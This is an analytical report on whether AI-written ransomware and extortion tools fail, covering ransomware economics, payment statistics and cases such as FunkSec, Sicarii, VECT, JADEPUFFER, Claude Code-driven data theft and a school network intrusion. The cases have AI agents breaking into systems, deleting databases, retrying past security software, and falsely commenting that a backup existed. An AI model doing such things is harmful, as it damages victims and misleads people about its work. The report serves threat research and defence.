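Ransomware-as-a-service splits the loss from a failure among several people. *Money Over Morals* (2023), a study of the Conti group, describes operators who develop the ransomware and process payments, and affiliates who usually negotiate with victims. *Inside LockBit* (2025), which analyses another group's chats and cryptocurrency payments, found that the group kept 20% of ransoms and its affiliates 80%. At that split, if a victim discovers before paying that the software can't restore its files and withholds $400,000, the affiliate loses $320,000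 and the operator $80,000. The affiliate therefore has good reason to want software that works in the current attack. But if the victim discovers the fault after paying, both keep their shares. The operator and the remaining affiliates then bear the damage to the brand, while any affiliate can leave for a competing service.

Many victims find out whether their files can be restored only after they pay, because the attacker sends the program that restores them after payment. Victims who get the attacker to restore a few sample files before paying can detect a complete failure, but may miss one that affects only certain files. Victims who pay to keep an attack quiet are also unlikely to warn others.

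Professional negotiators partly make up for this silence because they see many cases and remember which groups kept their promises. Cartwright and Cartwright suggest that police could undermine a strain's business by publicising its poor record of restoring files. If the strain usually did restore files, this would hurt some victims by discouraging payments that would have worked.

A large, long-lived ransomware service therefore has a strong reason to protect its reputation by avoiding faults in its software. A beginner with a new name and one or two planned attacks has a much weaker reason, and beginners are also the least able to find faults in generated code. A faulty program may cost them little future income, but they can still lose the present ransom if the victim notices the fault before paying.

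### Why data theft tolerates worse code

Suppose a company needs 20 databases to operate, and a ransomware program has a 95 percent chance of restoring each one, independently of the others. The company has only a 36 percent chance of recovering all 20. A thief whose program copies each database with the same reliability gets 19 on average, and threatening to publish 19 is almost as effective as threatening to publish 20.

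An attacker who steals data can also find mistakes sooner than one who uses ransomware. The data thief has the copy before making any demand, and so can open it, see what is missing and perhaps try again. With ransomware, a silent error may not appear until the victim tries to use the restored files.

Much of the work of extortion needs no new code. Coveware, which is owned by the backup company Veeam, negotiates with extortionists on victims' behalf. Its *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes attackers who favour legitimate cloud storage and file-transfer tools for taking data. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (October 2026) draws on leaked chats from a group that has largely given up encrypting networks. The group deceives employees and copies data from cloud services, which avoids the expensive and laborious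 job of deploying ransomware.

A data thief still needs the victim's trust, because the victim is paying for a promise not to release the data, and better programming can't make that promise more believable. When police took down LockBit in 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. *Game Theory of Data-selling Ransomware* finds that maximising reputation is critical for extortionists who only encrypt files or threaten to publish them, but not for those who can also sell the data and so make money even if the victim refuses to pay.

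Extortion can fail even when the software works. Since 2021, the Clop group has run a series of campaigns that steal data from many users of the same business software at once, without encrypting anything. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25 percent of victims paid in the first campaign, about 20 percent in the second and 2.5 percent in the third. In the fourth, none of the victims in Coveware's caseload paid. The thefts succeeded each time, but victims had learned that paying did them little good.

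The kind of data stolen can also affect whether victims pay. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports that known payments to ShinyHunters averaged about $600,000 per victim in 2026, while the security company GuidePoint had confirmed no payments from a recent Clop campaign. Clop had mostly taken engineering files, which put less regulatory pressure on a victim than customers' personal data does.

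### How common each form is, and how often victims pay

Estimates of the share of attacks that involve only theft differ widely. Coveware confirmed data theft in 94 percent of its cases in the last quarter of 2025 and encryption in 68 percent, which leaves about a third with no encryption. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 organisations hit by ransomware, found that only 2 percent had faced extortion without encryption. Attackers had encrypted data in 56 percent of cases, and most of the other victims had stopped the attack before encryption. Coveware's cases come from victims who sought help with extortion, while Sophos' respondents may not have counted pure data theft as ransomware.

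Coveware reports the most regular figures on extortion payments, based on its own cases. The figures for the third quarter of 2025 come from Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows*, except for the payment amounts, which are calculated from the percentage changes Coveware reported a quarter later.

| Quarter | Victims who paid, all cases | Victims who paid, theft only | Average payment | Median payment |
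|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 23% | 19% | About $377,000 | About $140,000 |
| Q4 2025 | About 20% | About 25% | $591,988 | $325,000 |
| Q2 2026 | A new record low | 15% | $1,880,612 | $150,000 |
| Q3 2026 | Slightly higher than in Q2 | Slightly higher than in Q2 | $1,025,278 | $400,000 |

Coveware thinks encryption puts more pressure on victims than data theft does, but these rates don't show a steady advantage for it. In the last quarter of 2025, victims of theft alone paid more often than victims overall. The largest payments that quarter typically came from companies that needed their systems back. In the second quarter of 2026, however, a few very large payments over stolen data drove up the average. Encryption may still be more dependable for a criminal, but the evidence is weaker than Coveware's wording suggests.

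Attacks have meanwhile increased. Check Point counted 2,830 victims on leak sites in the third quarter of 2026, the highest quarterly total on record. *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026) notes that several prominent organisations rejected large demands. GuidePoint, which counted 2,760 victims, found that the share of its own clients who paid fell in a year from 50 percent (nine of 18) to just under 21 percent (six of 29), though with so few clients the size of the drop is uncertain. Leak-site totals are also rough, because the criminals compile the lists and often remove victims who pay.

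The share of victims who pay has fallen over several years, though Coveware's payment rates rose slightly from their record low in the third quarter of 2026. Nearly 80 percent of incidents that quarter still ended without a payment. Sophos found a much higher payment rate, 48 percent, among victims whose data was encrypted, but this was still the lowest in three years.

Faulty ransomware probably isn't the main reason for the decline in payments. In Sophos' survey, the share of victims with encrypted data who restored it from backups rose from 54 to 66 percent in a year, and Coveware attributes much of the decline to better preparation and a growing belief that paying attackers not to release stolen data doesn't work. The low payment rate also makes reliable recovery less valuable to the attacker. If four in five victims refuse to pay, a faulty decryption tool can lose the attacker a ransom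 in at most one attack in five.

### Ransomware failed before AI too

Figures on recovery after payment vary widely. According to *Ransomware* (2022), a study of attacks on Windows networks, 98 percent of companies that paid in the second half of 2019 received a working decryption tool. Cartwright and Cartwright cite a 2018 survey in which only about half of those who paid recovered their data. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* cites the company's own 2025 report, in which only 10 percent of payers recovered more than 90 percent of their data and most recovered less than half.

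These figures may be consistent. A tool can work and still leave some files damaged, so the 98 percent may include companies that recovered only part of their data. Veeam sells backup software and has a commercial interest in showing that payment is a poor way to recover. Sophos' survey can't resolve the difference because it combined paying the ransom and getting data back in a single answer, with no separate option for victims who paid and recovered nothing.

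The figures also don't show how often the software was at fault, because some criminals take the money and never intend to return anything. Cartwright and Cartwright point out that a 50 percent recovery rate could come from equal numbers of honest and dishonest groups, or from groups that each return files half the time. There is no good estimate of how many strains had serious faults, only evidence that faults were familiar well before language models could write useful programs.

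*Ransomware* (2022) describes one such case, UltraCrypter, whose payment system appeared not to work properly, so its developers offered victims support. The developers of another strain, SamSam, also gave technical help to ensure paying victims recovered their data. This suggests that at least some criminals took the reputation argument seriously.

LockBit was far larger and had a reputation to protect, but *Inside LockBit* found several cases in the group's leaked chats where victims paid and couldn't recover their data. The chats are better evidence that recovery failed than of why it failed, though they do show that buying ransomware from an established service doesn't guarantee recovery.

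Other faults let victims recover their files without paying. Cartwright and colleagues wrote in 2019 that this was still true of many variants, while some "fake" ransomware simply destroyed the files. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017) cites a 2015 report on a flawed strain and a 2016 article titled *The Rise of Low Quality Ransomware*. Free recovery isn't always a sign of bad code, though. CryptoLocker was one of the first technically sound strains, and its victims could recover their files free after a police operation in 2014 only because investigators had found the criminals' database.

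Human-written ransomware fails too, so the faults in recent operations such as Sicarii, VECT and JADEPUFFER don't by themselves show that AI caused them.

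## Which extortion attacks were spoiled by faulty code, and was AI the cause?

Researchers have linked four extortion operations to both faulty software and AI. Paying the ransom would not have recovered everything that victims of Sicarii, VECT and the first JADEPUFFER attack lost. A fault in FunkSec's ransomware eventually let its victims recover their files for free. The evidence that a language model wrote the faulty code is strong only for JADEPUFFER, and a person set up that attack. These cases show that AI-assisted ransomware can fail badly, but they don't show that it fails more often than other ransomware, partly because researchers have less reason to ask who wrote code that works.

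### FunkSec

FunkSec appeared in late 2024 and claimed more than 85 victims in December, more than any other ransomware group that month. According to Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025), that total probably exaggerated both the number of real victims and the group's skill. Some of the data the group published came from older leaks by politically motivated hackers, and a leading member had asked on a forum what hackers do with leaked data. The group's ransom demands were sometimes as low as $10,000.

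The fault in FunkSec's ransomware helped victims. *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats*, the security company ZeroFox's analysis of extortion by AI agents, says that sloppy work by the group enabled the antivirus maker Avast to release a free program that restores the files. Victims who had kept their encrypted files could then recover them without paying. The program came too late for anyone who had already paid, and it is unknown how reliably FunkSec restored their files.

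Check Point Research judged that FunkSec had probably used AI to develop its tools. The comments in its programs, including part of the ransomware's source code, were in perfect English, although its members wrote very basic English elsewhere. But a model can also add comments to code that a person wrote. The group credited an AI agent in some of its posts, but Check Point Research thought it had probably given the agent the source code and published its output. If so, the credit doesn't show that AI wrote the code. AI probably helped FunkSec, but there is little evidence connecting it with the fault that helped Avast.

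That help may still have been useful. Check Point Research thinks AI let an inexperienced author improve the ransomware quickly, with many of the new versions only days apart.

### Sicarii

The ransomware group Sicarii began advertising for affiliates in December 2025. The next month, researchers at the security company Halcyon found that neither the victims nor the criminals could restore the files it encrypted, according to Computer Weekly's *Broken decryptor leaves Sicarii ransomware victims adrift*. Halcyon's Cynthia Kaiser advised victims not to pay because "you won't get anything useful back." The company made an exception only if someone independent confirmed that the group had fixed the fault.

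It is hard to say how many victims this affected. Check Point Research's *Sicarii Ransomware* (2026), published in mid-January, found only one victim on the group's leak site, a Greek manufacturer. The group's main operator claimed in private messages to have attacked three to six victims in about a month, all of whom paid. If that is true, and the software already had the fault, those victims paid for files that nobody could restore, and the fault lost Sicarii no ransoms. But the operator also called the Greek company "just a test", which would be odd if several real extortions had already succeeded.

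Sicarii may also have cared less than most extortionists about whether victims could recover their files. Its software stole data before encrypting anything, so the group could use the stolen data as a threat even if it couldn't restore files. The software also included a component meant to wipe disks and stop the computer from starting, which would have harmed victims even if the encryption had been reversible. Check Point Research suspected that the group's overtly Israeli identity was fake and considered that it might want influence as well as money.

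Halcyon had "moderate confidence that the developers may have used AI-assisted tooling", and said that this could have contributed to the fault. The operator told Check Point Research that AI tools had helped to build the leak site. That makes it more likely that the group also used AI elsewhere, although building a website is a different task from writing ransomware.

Check Point Research also examined the ransomware in detail and called its functions credible, without mentioning that victims couldn't recover their files. If specialists can analyze a program without reporting such a serious fault, a beginner who only checks that the files become unreadable is unlikely to find it. Other ransomware may have similar faults that nobody has reported.

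### VECT

VECT is a ransomware service that first appeared in December 2025. It later gave every registered member of BreachForums, a large criminal forum, access to its software, so thousands of people could become affiliates without any test of skill. Check Point's researchers obtained the software through a forum account. Check Point Research's *VECT* (2026) reports that the software permanently destroys part of every file larger than 128 kilobytes, which includes most office documents, databases and backups. Even VECT could fully restore only smaller files. The fault was in every publicly available version, including one that predates the February 2026 release of VECT 2.0. A second company, Morphisec, found more problems in the Windows version, according to VPNCentral's *VECT 2.0 ransomware can damage files its own decryptor may not restore*.

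Victims could easily have missed the fault before paying. VECT's ransom note offers to restore up to four small files as a test. If those files are below the 128-kilobyte limit, the test succeeds without exposing the fault. Check Point Research made the fault public in April 2026.

There is little evidence of how much VECT earned or lost. Its leak site listed only two victims that April, both affected by earlier attacks from its partner TeamPCP, which hides malicious code in popular software tools. Publicity about the fault can't explain the low number, because the researchers counted the victims before they published. In July, Wes (2026), in *[FORECAST] TeamPCP shows why package cleanup is not containment* mentioned several claims about named victims but only "at least one" verified use of VECT.

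Check Point Research suspected AI because some versions of VECT do not run on computers in Ukraine, a detail that has nothing to do with restoring files. Ransomware commonly spared former Soviet countries before 2022, but most groups stopped sparing Ukraine after Russia's invasion. The researchers' two theories were that a language model had written this part of the program from out-of-date training material, or that VECT had reused old code.

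Check Point told the press that the detail pointed to leaked ransomware from before 2022 and that AI assistance "cannot be ruled out", in a statement reproduced in ITWeb's *VECT ransomware* (2026). Both theories could be true, since a criminal can give old code to a model and ask for changes. The origin of a list of countries is also weak evidence of who wrote the part of the program that destroys files.

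The statement also described VECT's developers as probable newcomers. Some settings the group advertised to affiliates had no effect, a mistake that Check Point said basic testing would have caught. VECT distributed the code to thousands of people without checking it properly, whether it came from a model, a leak or a person.

### JADEPUFFER's first attack

On 1 July 2026, the security company Sysdig described an attack by an operator it named JADEPUFFER. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, called the attack the first documented case of ransomware run by an AI agent from start to finish. The agent broke into an internet-facing server that ran software for building AI applications and searched it for passwords and other credentials. It then used an administrator's password to attack its main target, a separate database server. Clark could not establish where that password came from.

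The agent ran more than 600 different pieces of code during the JADEPUFFER operation. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a note demanding payment in bitcoin. But it kept no means of restoring the records, so the victim could not have recovered them by paying.

The same agent was good at correcting other mistakes. When an account it had created on the target didn't work, it diagnosed the problem and submitted a successful fix 31 seconds after the failed login. It could do this because a failed login produces a result that an agent can read and respond to. The encryption fault was silent, and would have been discovered only when somebody tried to restore the records.

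The agent also deleted entire databases. It wrote in a code comment that it had already backed up the data to another server, but Clark found no evidence of a backup. The deletion worked as intended, so better encryption code would not have saved those databases. If the comment was false, it reflected either a mistake about the agent's earlier work or a plan that never included keeping the data.

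The payment address was also a problem, because it is a standard example in Bitcoin's developer documentation. The agent may have reproduced it from its training data, in which case any ransom would have gone to a stranger, or the address may belong to the operator. It is a live account that has received about 46 bitcoin in 737 transactions, with every deposit quickly moved elsewhere. The operator could be moving the money, but so could a stranger who controls the address and collects what people send to it by mistake. Clark could not tell which explanation was right.

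Clark gives four reasons for thinking that a language model ran the attack:

- The code was full of comments explaining the agent's choices, including which databases were worth the most. People rarely write such comments in code they intend to use once.
- The agent quickly produced corrections that fitted each failure.
- It read ordinary text on the target and acted on its meaning.
- The payment address looks like something a model might remember.

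The corrections are the most convincing evidence, because a prepared script can also work fast but would need a suitable response to every unexpected failure. The payment address is the weakest, since the operator may have chosen it. Overall, the evidence is much better than for FunkSec, Sicarii or VECT, because Sysdig could watch the code change during the attack instead of inferring its history from a finished program.

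The entry server may have been a decoy, a system that researchers deliberately leave open to study attackers. One sign is that Clark describes the text the agent read as "planted". Another is that the server was still open when JADEPUFFER returned after Sysdig had published its findings, though real companies can also be slow to fix their systems.

Clark describes the database server as a separate production system, so the damage there may have been real even if the entry server was a decoy. But the account relies on code that Sysdig captured at the entry server, and that code shows what the agent tried to do more clearly than what the victim lost.

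### How much was the operator's fault?

*The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) quotes Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, who complained that many reports treated JADEPUFFER as the name of the AI and forgot the person directing it. Walton thought that person looked like an amateur because they had let a model encrypt a system without making sure that anyone could decrypt it, and had not supplied a bitcoin address. The claim about the address goes further than the evidence, since the address may have been the operator's own.

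Sysdig has confirmed part of Walton's argument. ZeroFox reports that, according to Sysdig, a human set up the operation, chose the victim and provided the servers. Nobody outside the operation knows what the agent was told to do. It failed if the operator asked for a working extortion scheme, but did roughly what it was told if the operator asked only for encrypted data and a ransom note.

Even if the operator was at fault, the model may have been too. A more careful operator using the same model might have kept the means of recovery, but would have needed more skill and time, which removes part of the reason for using an agent.

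### JADEPUFFER's second campaign

JADEPUFFER returned within weeks with different software. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026), published on 20 July, describes a finished ransomware program called ENCFORGE that targets about 180 types of file, including trained AI models. Clark estimates that replacing one model could cost a company $75,000 to $500,000. The ransom note gave the same email address as the first note, which is the main evidence that the same operator was responsible.

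ENCFORGE can't steal data, and Sysdig saw no sign of a leak site or of data theft by other means during the attack. JADEPUFFER could therefore threaten victims only with the loss of their files, so it had to persuade them that paying would bring the files back. The ransom note promised a decryption key within 48 hours. As Clark describes it, the program's design would let someone with the right key restore the files, which was impossible after the first attack.

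ZeroFox says that ENCFORGE corrected the earlier fault, and takes this as a sign that the operator deliberately learned from the first campaign. That is plausible, but ZeroFox also suggests that the operator may have had ENCFORGE before the first attack. In that case, the operator switched to a better program that was already available instead of correcting the fault.

It is unknown whether a language model or a person wrote ENCFORGE. If a model wrote it, the fault held JADEPUFFER back for only about three weeks. If a person wrote it, or the operator bought it, JADEPUFFER had stopped relying on generated code for the part of the attack where a silent error would do the most harm to the attack. That would support the idea that unreliability limits what criminals use models for. Clark notes that the program's help text describes its functions, as is often the case with AI-run attackers' tools,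 but many ordinary programs written by people do the same.

In either case, JADEPUFFER had switched from generating its encryption code live to using saved code, which it could test in advance. The agent still wrote code during the attack to get ENCFORGE running. When its first method failed, it built and revised six scripts in under five and a half minutes, each correcting a problem in the one before. The operator was now using live generation mainly for a task where failures were visible and retrying was easy, which was sensible even if unplanned.

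It is also unknown whether ENCFORGE would have restored a victim's files. Even with a sound design, the operator would have had to supply the right key and a working decryption program.

### How researchers recognise AI-written code

Turning source code into a finished program normally removes the comments, so investigators who recover only the program lose one of the clearest signs that a model helped write it. A criminal who keeps the source code private can therefore hide a model's involvement unintentionally. FunkSec's author uploaded some source code to a public malware-scanning site, and JADEPUFFER's first attack used readable scripts, but VECT and ENCFORGE were finished programs.

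Criminals' claims about using AI are unreliable because an AI label can attract affiliates and press coverage. A group called Storm, which appeared in August 2026, advertises the "first AI powered, quantum resistant ransomware", and Check Point's *Storm Ransomware Is Scaling Fast and Selling an AI Powered Image* (2026) treats this as part of the group's sales pitch. Some of the malware in Unit 42's collection had little to do with AI beyond its name. Security companies can benefit from the label too. ZeroFox warns that reports of "confirmed AI agent integration" at established ransomware groups originate in marketing material and aren't supported by the original sources.

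Mistakes are an even worse guide to whether AI wrote a program. Beginners make strange mistakes without AI, and people who copy old code often keep parts they don't understand. If investigators take a serious fault as a sign that AI wrote a program, they also can't use that program as evidence that AI causes serious faults, because the reasoning would be circular.

Claims also tend to lose their caveats as a story spreads. Halcyon said that Sicarii's developers may have used AI, and that this could have contributed to the fault. Computer Weekly wrote that reliance on AI had "possibly" introduced the error. Admin By Request, a software company, said in a blog post that AI had "likely contributed", under a heading about AI-assisted coding gone wrong. Months later, ZeroFox referred to an "AI-introduced encryption bug", though it qualified this with "reportedly". None of the later accounts offers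 new evidence about who wrote the code, so they are no reason to be more confident than Halcyon was.

### Similar faults without the AI label

Ransomware destroyed files by mistake long before language models could have written it, and groups still make such mistakes in cases where nobody has suggested AI was involved. The most recent example is a pair of programs, SnowSoul and QingLong. Antipov (2026) reported in December, in *Деньги на бочку, а в бочке пусто* ("Cash on the barrel, but the barrel is empty"), that both have faults that can permanently destroy files even if the criminals supply valid keys.

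The findings come from a Check Point blog post about SnowSoul and its new extortion brand, United Legion. Check Point studied six samples and found four technically different versions of the ransomware. It identified the risk of data loss by reading the code and running laboratory tests, and did not examine damaged files from real victims, so the research shows that the programs can lose data but not how often they have done so. United Legion's site lists 43 supposed victims, mostly in China, and the median demand among the 16 with a published price is only $2,000. Nobody has independently confirmed all of these attacks.

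An earlier version of SnowSoul was too easy to reverse. In November 2025 the Chinese company 360 Digital Security released a tool that could restore files without the criminals' help, although nobody has shown that it works on the newer versions. The same operation later produced ransomware that may be impossible to reverse, and Antipov's article never mentions AI in connection with either fault.

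Established groups also spoil their own attacks. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Ransomware gang crashes own attack* described how Akira stopped its own encryption program when it disabled a victim's security software, which left it with only stolen data. TechRadar blamed only the gang in its headline. Check Point Research found that victims of Yurei, a group whose ransomware is based on publicly available code, may be able to recover some files without paying. Yurei relies mainly on the threat to publish stolen data, so this fault matters less to it than it would to JADEPUFFER.

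These cases are not a clean comparison group, because whoever wrote the ransomware may have used AI without leaving any sign of it. But they show that researchers don't automatically blame AI when ransomware breaks.

### Cases that never come to light

Even if every attribution to AI were correct, a list of known failures could not show how often AI-written ransomware fails. Suppose there are 100 ransomware programs, 20 written with AI and 80 without, and 10 percent of each kind have a serious fault. Two AI-written programs and eight human-written ones would then be faulty. If researchers look closely at authorship only after finding a fault, they will identify the two faulty AI-written programs and miss the 18 that work. Every AI-written program they know about will be faulty, even though AI-written programs fail no more often than the others.

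Mislabeling programs distorts the count further. If the researchers also mistake two of the eight faulty human-written programs for AI's work, they will report four AI failures, two of them in programs written by people.

Not all the known cases fit this pattern. Check Point Research called FunkSec AI-assisted without reporting any fault that would let victims recover their files, and Sysdig identified JADEPUFFER's agent mainly from its behaviour. Selection bias is a bigger concern with Sicarii and VECT, because the suggestion of AI came alongside the discovery of a serious fault.

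Successful groups also seem to use AI. Takeda's *Ransomware incidents in Japan in the first half of 2026* (2026) reports that Qilin, the second most active ransomware group in Japan in that period, appeared to use it. ScanNetSecurity's *中核メンバーわずか 9 人、AI とアフィリエイト活用で数カ月でトップクラスのランサムウェア犯罪組織に* (2026), an article about a Check Point report, describes a group with only nine core members that used AI and affiliates to become a leading ransomware operation within months. Neither case proves that a model can write a reliable program, because criminals can use AI for many jobs besides writing ransomware. But they show that a list of only FunkSec, Sicarii, VECT and JADEPUFFER leaves out some of the most capable users.

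ZeroFox expects this bias to continue, with inexperienced criminals testing unreliable agents in public while established groups develop theirs privately until they work well enough to use. The visible cases would then make AI-run extortion look less advanced than it is. This is a reasonable prediction about incentives, but it is hard to test because outsiders can't distinguish a group that hides its AI well from one that has none.

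Some failures also go unreported, because the intended victim may not notice an attack if the generated program never starts, and then nobody will investigate who wrote the code. Reported cases therefore probably leave out both the best and the worst AI-written ransomware, and overrepresent programs that caused damage but had flaws that interested researchers.

A fair comparison would need a sample of ransomware collected regardless of whether it worked, and reliable evidence of how its authors wrote it, such as development records seized by police. Researchers could then test whether each program restores files and compare the failure rates of programs written with and without AI. None of the reports on these four operations makes that comparison.

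## Which AI-assisted extortion operations worked despite errors?

Criminals have used AI agents to steal data from many organisations, and one ransomware affiliate apparently used a model to get from one British school into others. Some attempts failed during these operations, but most of the reported failures were easy to notice and took little effort to retry. There is much less evidence that AI-built encryption software worked for its buyers, and very little about how much money any of these criminals made.

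An extortion operation can work at one stage and fail at another. The extortionist has to break into the victim's computers, steal or lock data, make a demand that the victim believes, and collect the money. Investigators learn most about the early stages, because they can examine the victim's computers or the attacker's account with an AI company. Payments are harder to see, so an operation that looks successful may have earned nothing.

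### Data theft with a coding agent

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, for data-theft extortion against at least 17 organisations in about a month. The victims included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal gave the agent standing instructions about preferred methods, but let it decide how to get into networks and which data to take. The agent also read victims' financial records to decide how much to demand, and wrote a ransom note for each victim. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in bitcoin, and a few were higher.

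The agent's first attempts did not always work. Anthropic says some of the agent's tools failed to get past security software, and the agent then tried other approaches. Anthropic also wrote a simulated example of the agent's notes to illustrate the case, which includes a list of abandoned targets.

Failures like these did little to hinder the data theft, because the operator was not after any particular organisation. The agent scanned thousands of internet-facing systems and pursued the ones that looked vulnerable. If it had failed against four organisations in five, the operator would have needed to try about 85 to reach 17, and would have lost mainly time on the other 68. A failure against one organisation also doesn't spoil a theft from another.

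A mistake in the ransom calculation, by contrast, could go unnoticed. If the agent misread a victim's accounts, it might have demanded more than the victim could pay, and the operator would have seen only a refusal. Anthropic does not say whether the amounts demanded were sensible.

It does not report any payments either. The figure of 17 organisations is also uncertain. The full report says that the operation "potentially" affected that many, while Anthropic's announcement, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), says that the criminal targeted them. The agent did steal sensitive records from several victims, including a defence contractor and a financial institution, but it is not known whether the extortion worked.

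The evidence that AI was involved is much stronger here than for Sicarii or VECT, because the agent ran on Anthropic's service and the company could see what it did, rather than having to infer a model's role from a finished program. Anthropic does, however, have an interest in presenting its models as capable and its investigators as effective.

A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described larger thefts by suspected affiliates of the data-theft group ShinyHunters. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted stolen material on a public website to press the company to pay. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work.

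These operators often gave an agent a general goal, such as retrieving data from a set of targets, and let it write scripts and run them repeatedly until the task was done. Anthropic thinks many of the operators did not understand the systems they were stealing from, so they could not have checked the code by reading it. They didn't need to, because they could see whether the data had arrived. In most of the hacking operations in the report, people still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had taken.

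Retrying did not always help. A Russian-speaking criminal in the same report stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it from the victim or other buyers. The criminal later attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, using small variations on one method, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. More than a dozen approaches to that goal failed. The failed attempts took few resources, but more attempts are useful only if at least some of them can succeed.

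Carelessness that exposes the attacker harms any kind of extortion operation. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate revealed several account credentials and the address of a server used in the thefts. Anthropic does not say whether a person or a model made those mistakes. It banned the accounts and passed information to the authorities, but reports no arrests.

None of these thefts needed the best models available. The operators in the 2026 report used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, not the more capable Fable or Mythos models, and the models in the 2025 case are now well over a year old. These cases show that data theft with an unreliable agent can work, but not how often it does, because Anthropic selected the most notable and novel cases it had found and says they are not typical. They probably overrepresent success, just as well-known cases of broken ransomware overrepresent failure.

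### Ransomware from a seller who couldn't fix it alone

In the other extortion case in Anthropic's 2025 report, a seller in the UK had been advertising AI-built ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025. Anthropic judged that the seller could not write the encryption or fix problems in the software without Claude's help.

The price range of $400 to $1,200 usually given in news reports of the case covers three different products. The ransomware alone cost $400, a kit that added software for managing victims cost $800, and a tool for hiding programs from antivirus software cost $1,200.

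Anthropic described the ransomware as capable in its technical analysis. Its features included measures to prevent crashes during encryption and a separate program for restoring files. That program makes the ransomware better than JADEPUFFER's first attack, which left no means of recovery, but its inclusion doesn't show that a paying victim would get every file back. Check Point Research had also found Sicarii's functions credible.

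The announcement says the packages "were sold" to other criminals, but neither it nor the full report identifies a buyer, a victim or a ransom payment. The full report mostly describes advertising, including video demonstrations. A demonstration can show files becoming unreadable and perhaps a few being restored, but not how the software performs on a large company's network. The seller's product looked finished, but there is no public evidence of whether it worked for anyone who used it.

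The seller could tolerate faults because buyers paid a fixed price in advance instead of a share of each ransom. If an attack failed, the buyer would bear the loss. The seller risked only a bad reputation on the forums, which the seller could escape by changing names.

The low prices also meant that less money was at stake. This seller would have needed to sell 100 of the $800 kits to earn the $80,000 that LockBit would have taken from a single $400,000 ransom. Criminals with access to an established service had little reason to risk a ransom of that size on untested software just to save a few thousand dollars, so the most likely customers were people no such service would accept.

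Anthropic banned the seller's account. Any copies already sold would have kept working, because the code was already saved. But the seller would have needed another model to deal with complaints, and a buyer in the middle of an extortion can't wait long for a repair.

### Retries inside a school network

In a ransomware attack that Baciu investigated for Bitdefender, a person and a model apparently shared the work. An affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group broke into a UK school that belonged to a larger group of schools, each with its own network of accounts and computers. The attacker reached other schools by linking these networks so that accounts from one could log in to another.

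The evidence that the attacker used a language model is mostly timing. On 13 September, the attacker ran a command and repeated it unchanged 41 seconds later. The attacker then tried a version with one small change after another 49 seconds, and a complete rewrite for a different tool 47 seconds after that. A person would normally need longer for a rewrite than for a small change. Across nine retries, the delay was always between 40 and 101 seconds, however much of the command had changed.

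Before that sequence of retries, the attacker's commands were simpler and came much more slowly, two to sixteen minutes apart, which is about the pace of someone reading the output and deciding what to do. Baciu thinks a person chose each task and a model handled the retries.

Bitdefender could not examine the attacker's computer, so it doesn't know which model the attacker used or where it ran. A person may have been copying text between the model and the victim's network, in which case the attacker was not strictly using an agent, although the division of labour would have been much the same.

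The mistakes also looked like those of a language model. One request to the school's backup software did not match the manufacturer's documentation, which Baciu considers typical of a model writing from memory. The attacker left numbered revisions of the same script, which suggests that earlier versions had needed changes.

To link the networks, both sides have to be set up correctly and in the right order, and one wrong detail stops the link from working. But a wrong detail also produces an error that the model can read and respond to. Baciu suggests, as an interpretation rather than a finding, that this makes models suited to such repetitive configuration. Because nearly every failure is visible, retries can make up for a low success rate.

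The attacker spent between 7 and 14 minutes in total waiting on the nine retries. Each failed attempt also gives the victim another chance to notice, so retrying carries little risk only while nobody is watching closely. If every failure had a 2 percent chance of alerting somebody, nine failures would go unnoticed 83 percent of the time, and 50 failures only 36 percent of the time. Baciu points out that new links between networks are rare and therefore easy to spot.

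There is no sign that the model wrote the encryption program, where a silent error would matter most. Apart from that program and a handful of public tools, the attacker used software already on the schools' computers. As an affiliate of the 3AM group, the attacker probably got saved encryption code from the group and relied on a model for tasks that produced an immediate result. JADEPUFFER adopted a similar arrangement only after its first attack had destroyed the victim's data.

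### A script labelled "fully fixed"

In June 2026, the security company Huntress investigated a break-in where the attacker had used an AI-generated script to map the victim's network. *Vibe-Coded Malware Caught in Active Directory Attack* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the script's title began with "100% Working" and ended with "FULLY FIXED". Huntress took the title as a sign that the attacker had kept pasting error messages into a model until the script ran.

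The script worked. It found the server that manages the network's accounts, copied lists of users, computers and groups into spreadsheets, and produced a neat summary that Huntress thinks the model added unprompted. The title alone would be weak evidence that the script worked, since a model can label a program fixed when it isn't.

The attacker had checked the result without reading the code closely. The script still contained a placeholder server name from the model. It evidently worked anyway, perhaps because it had five ways of finding the server it needed. Huntress considered that over-engineered and thought a human programmer would have chosen one. But for a user who can't tell which method will work on an unfamiliar network, the extra four are useful protection against a fault in any one of them.

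Huntress reconstructed the full script, including its comments, from the victim's logs. Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* calls the script "undeniably AI-generated". Paganini (2026), in *Attacker Used AI to Build Custom PowerShell Recon Malware*, says only that the attacker "almost certainly" made it by prompting a model.

The attacker used generated code for only part of the operation. He or she logged in with stolen credentials and copied the data out with legitimate cloud tools, which is why Huntress concluded that "AI isn't changing the game". Mascellino mentions no ransom demand, so the theft may have had some other purpose. The case is still relevant to extortion, because data thieves and extortionists who steal data both need to know where a company keeps its files. A script that missed a few computers would have made the theft less complete without ruining it.

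### Where attackers use AI, and how often

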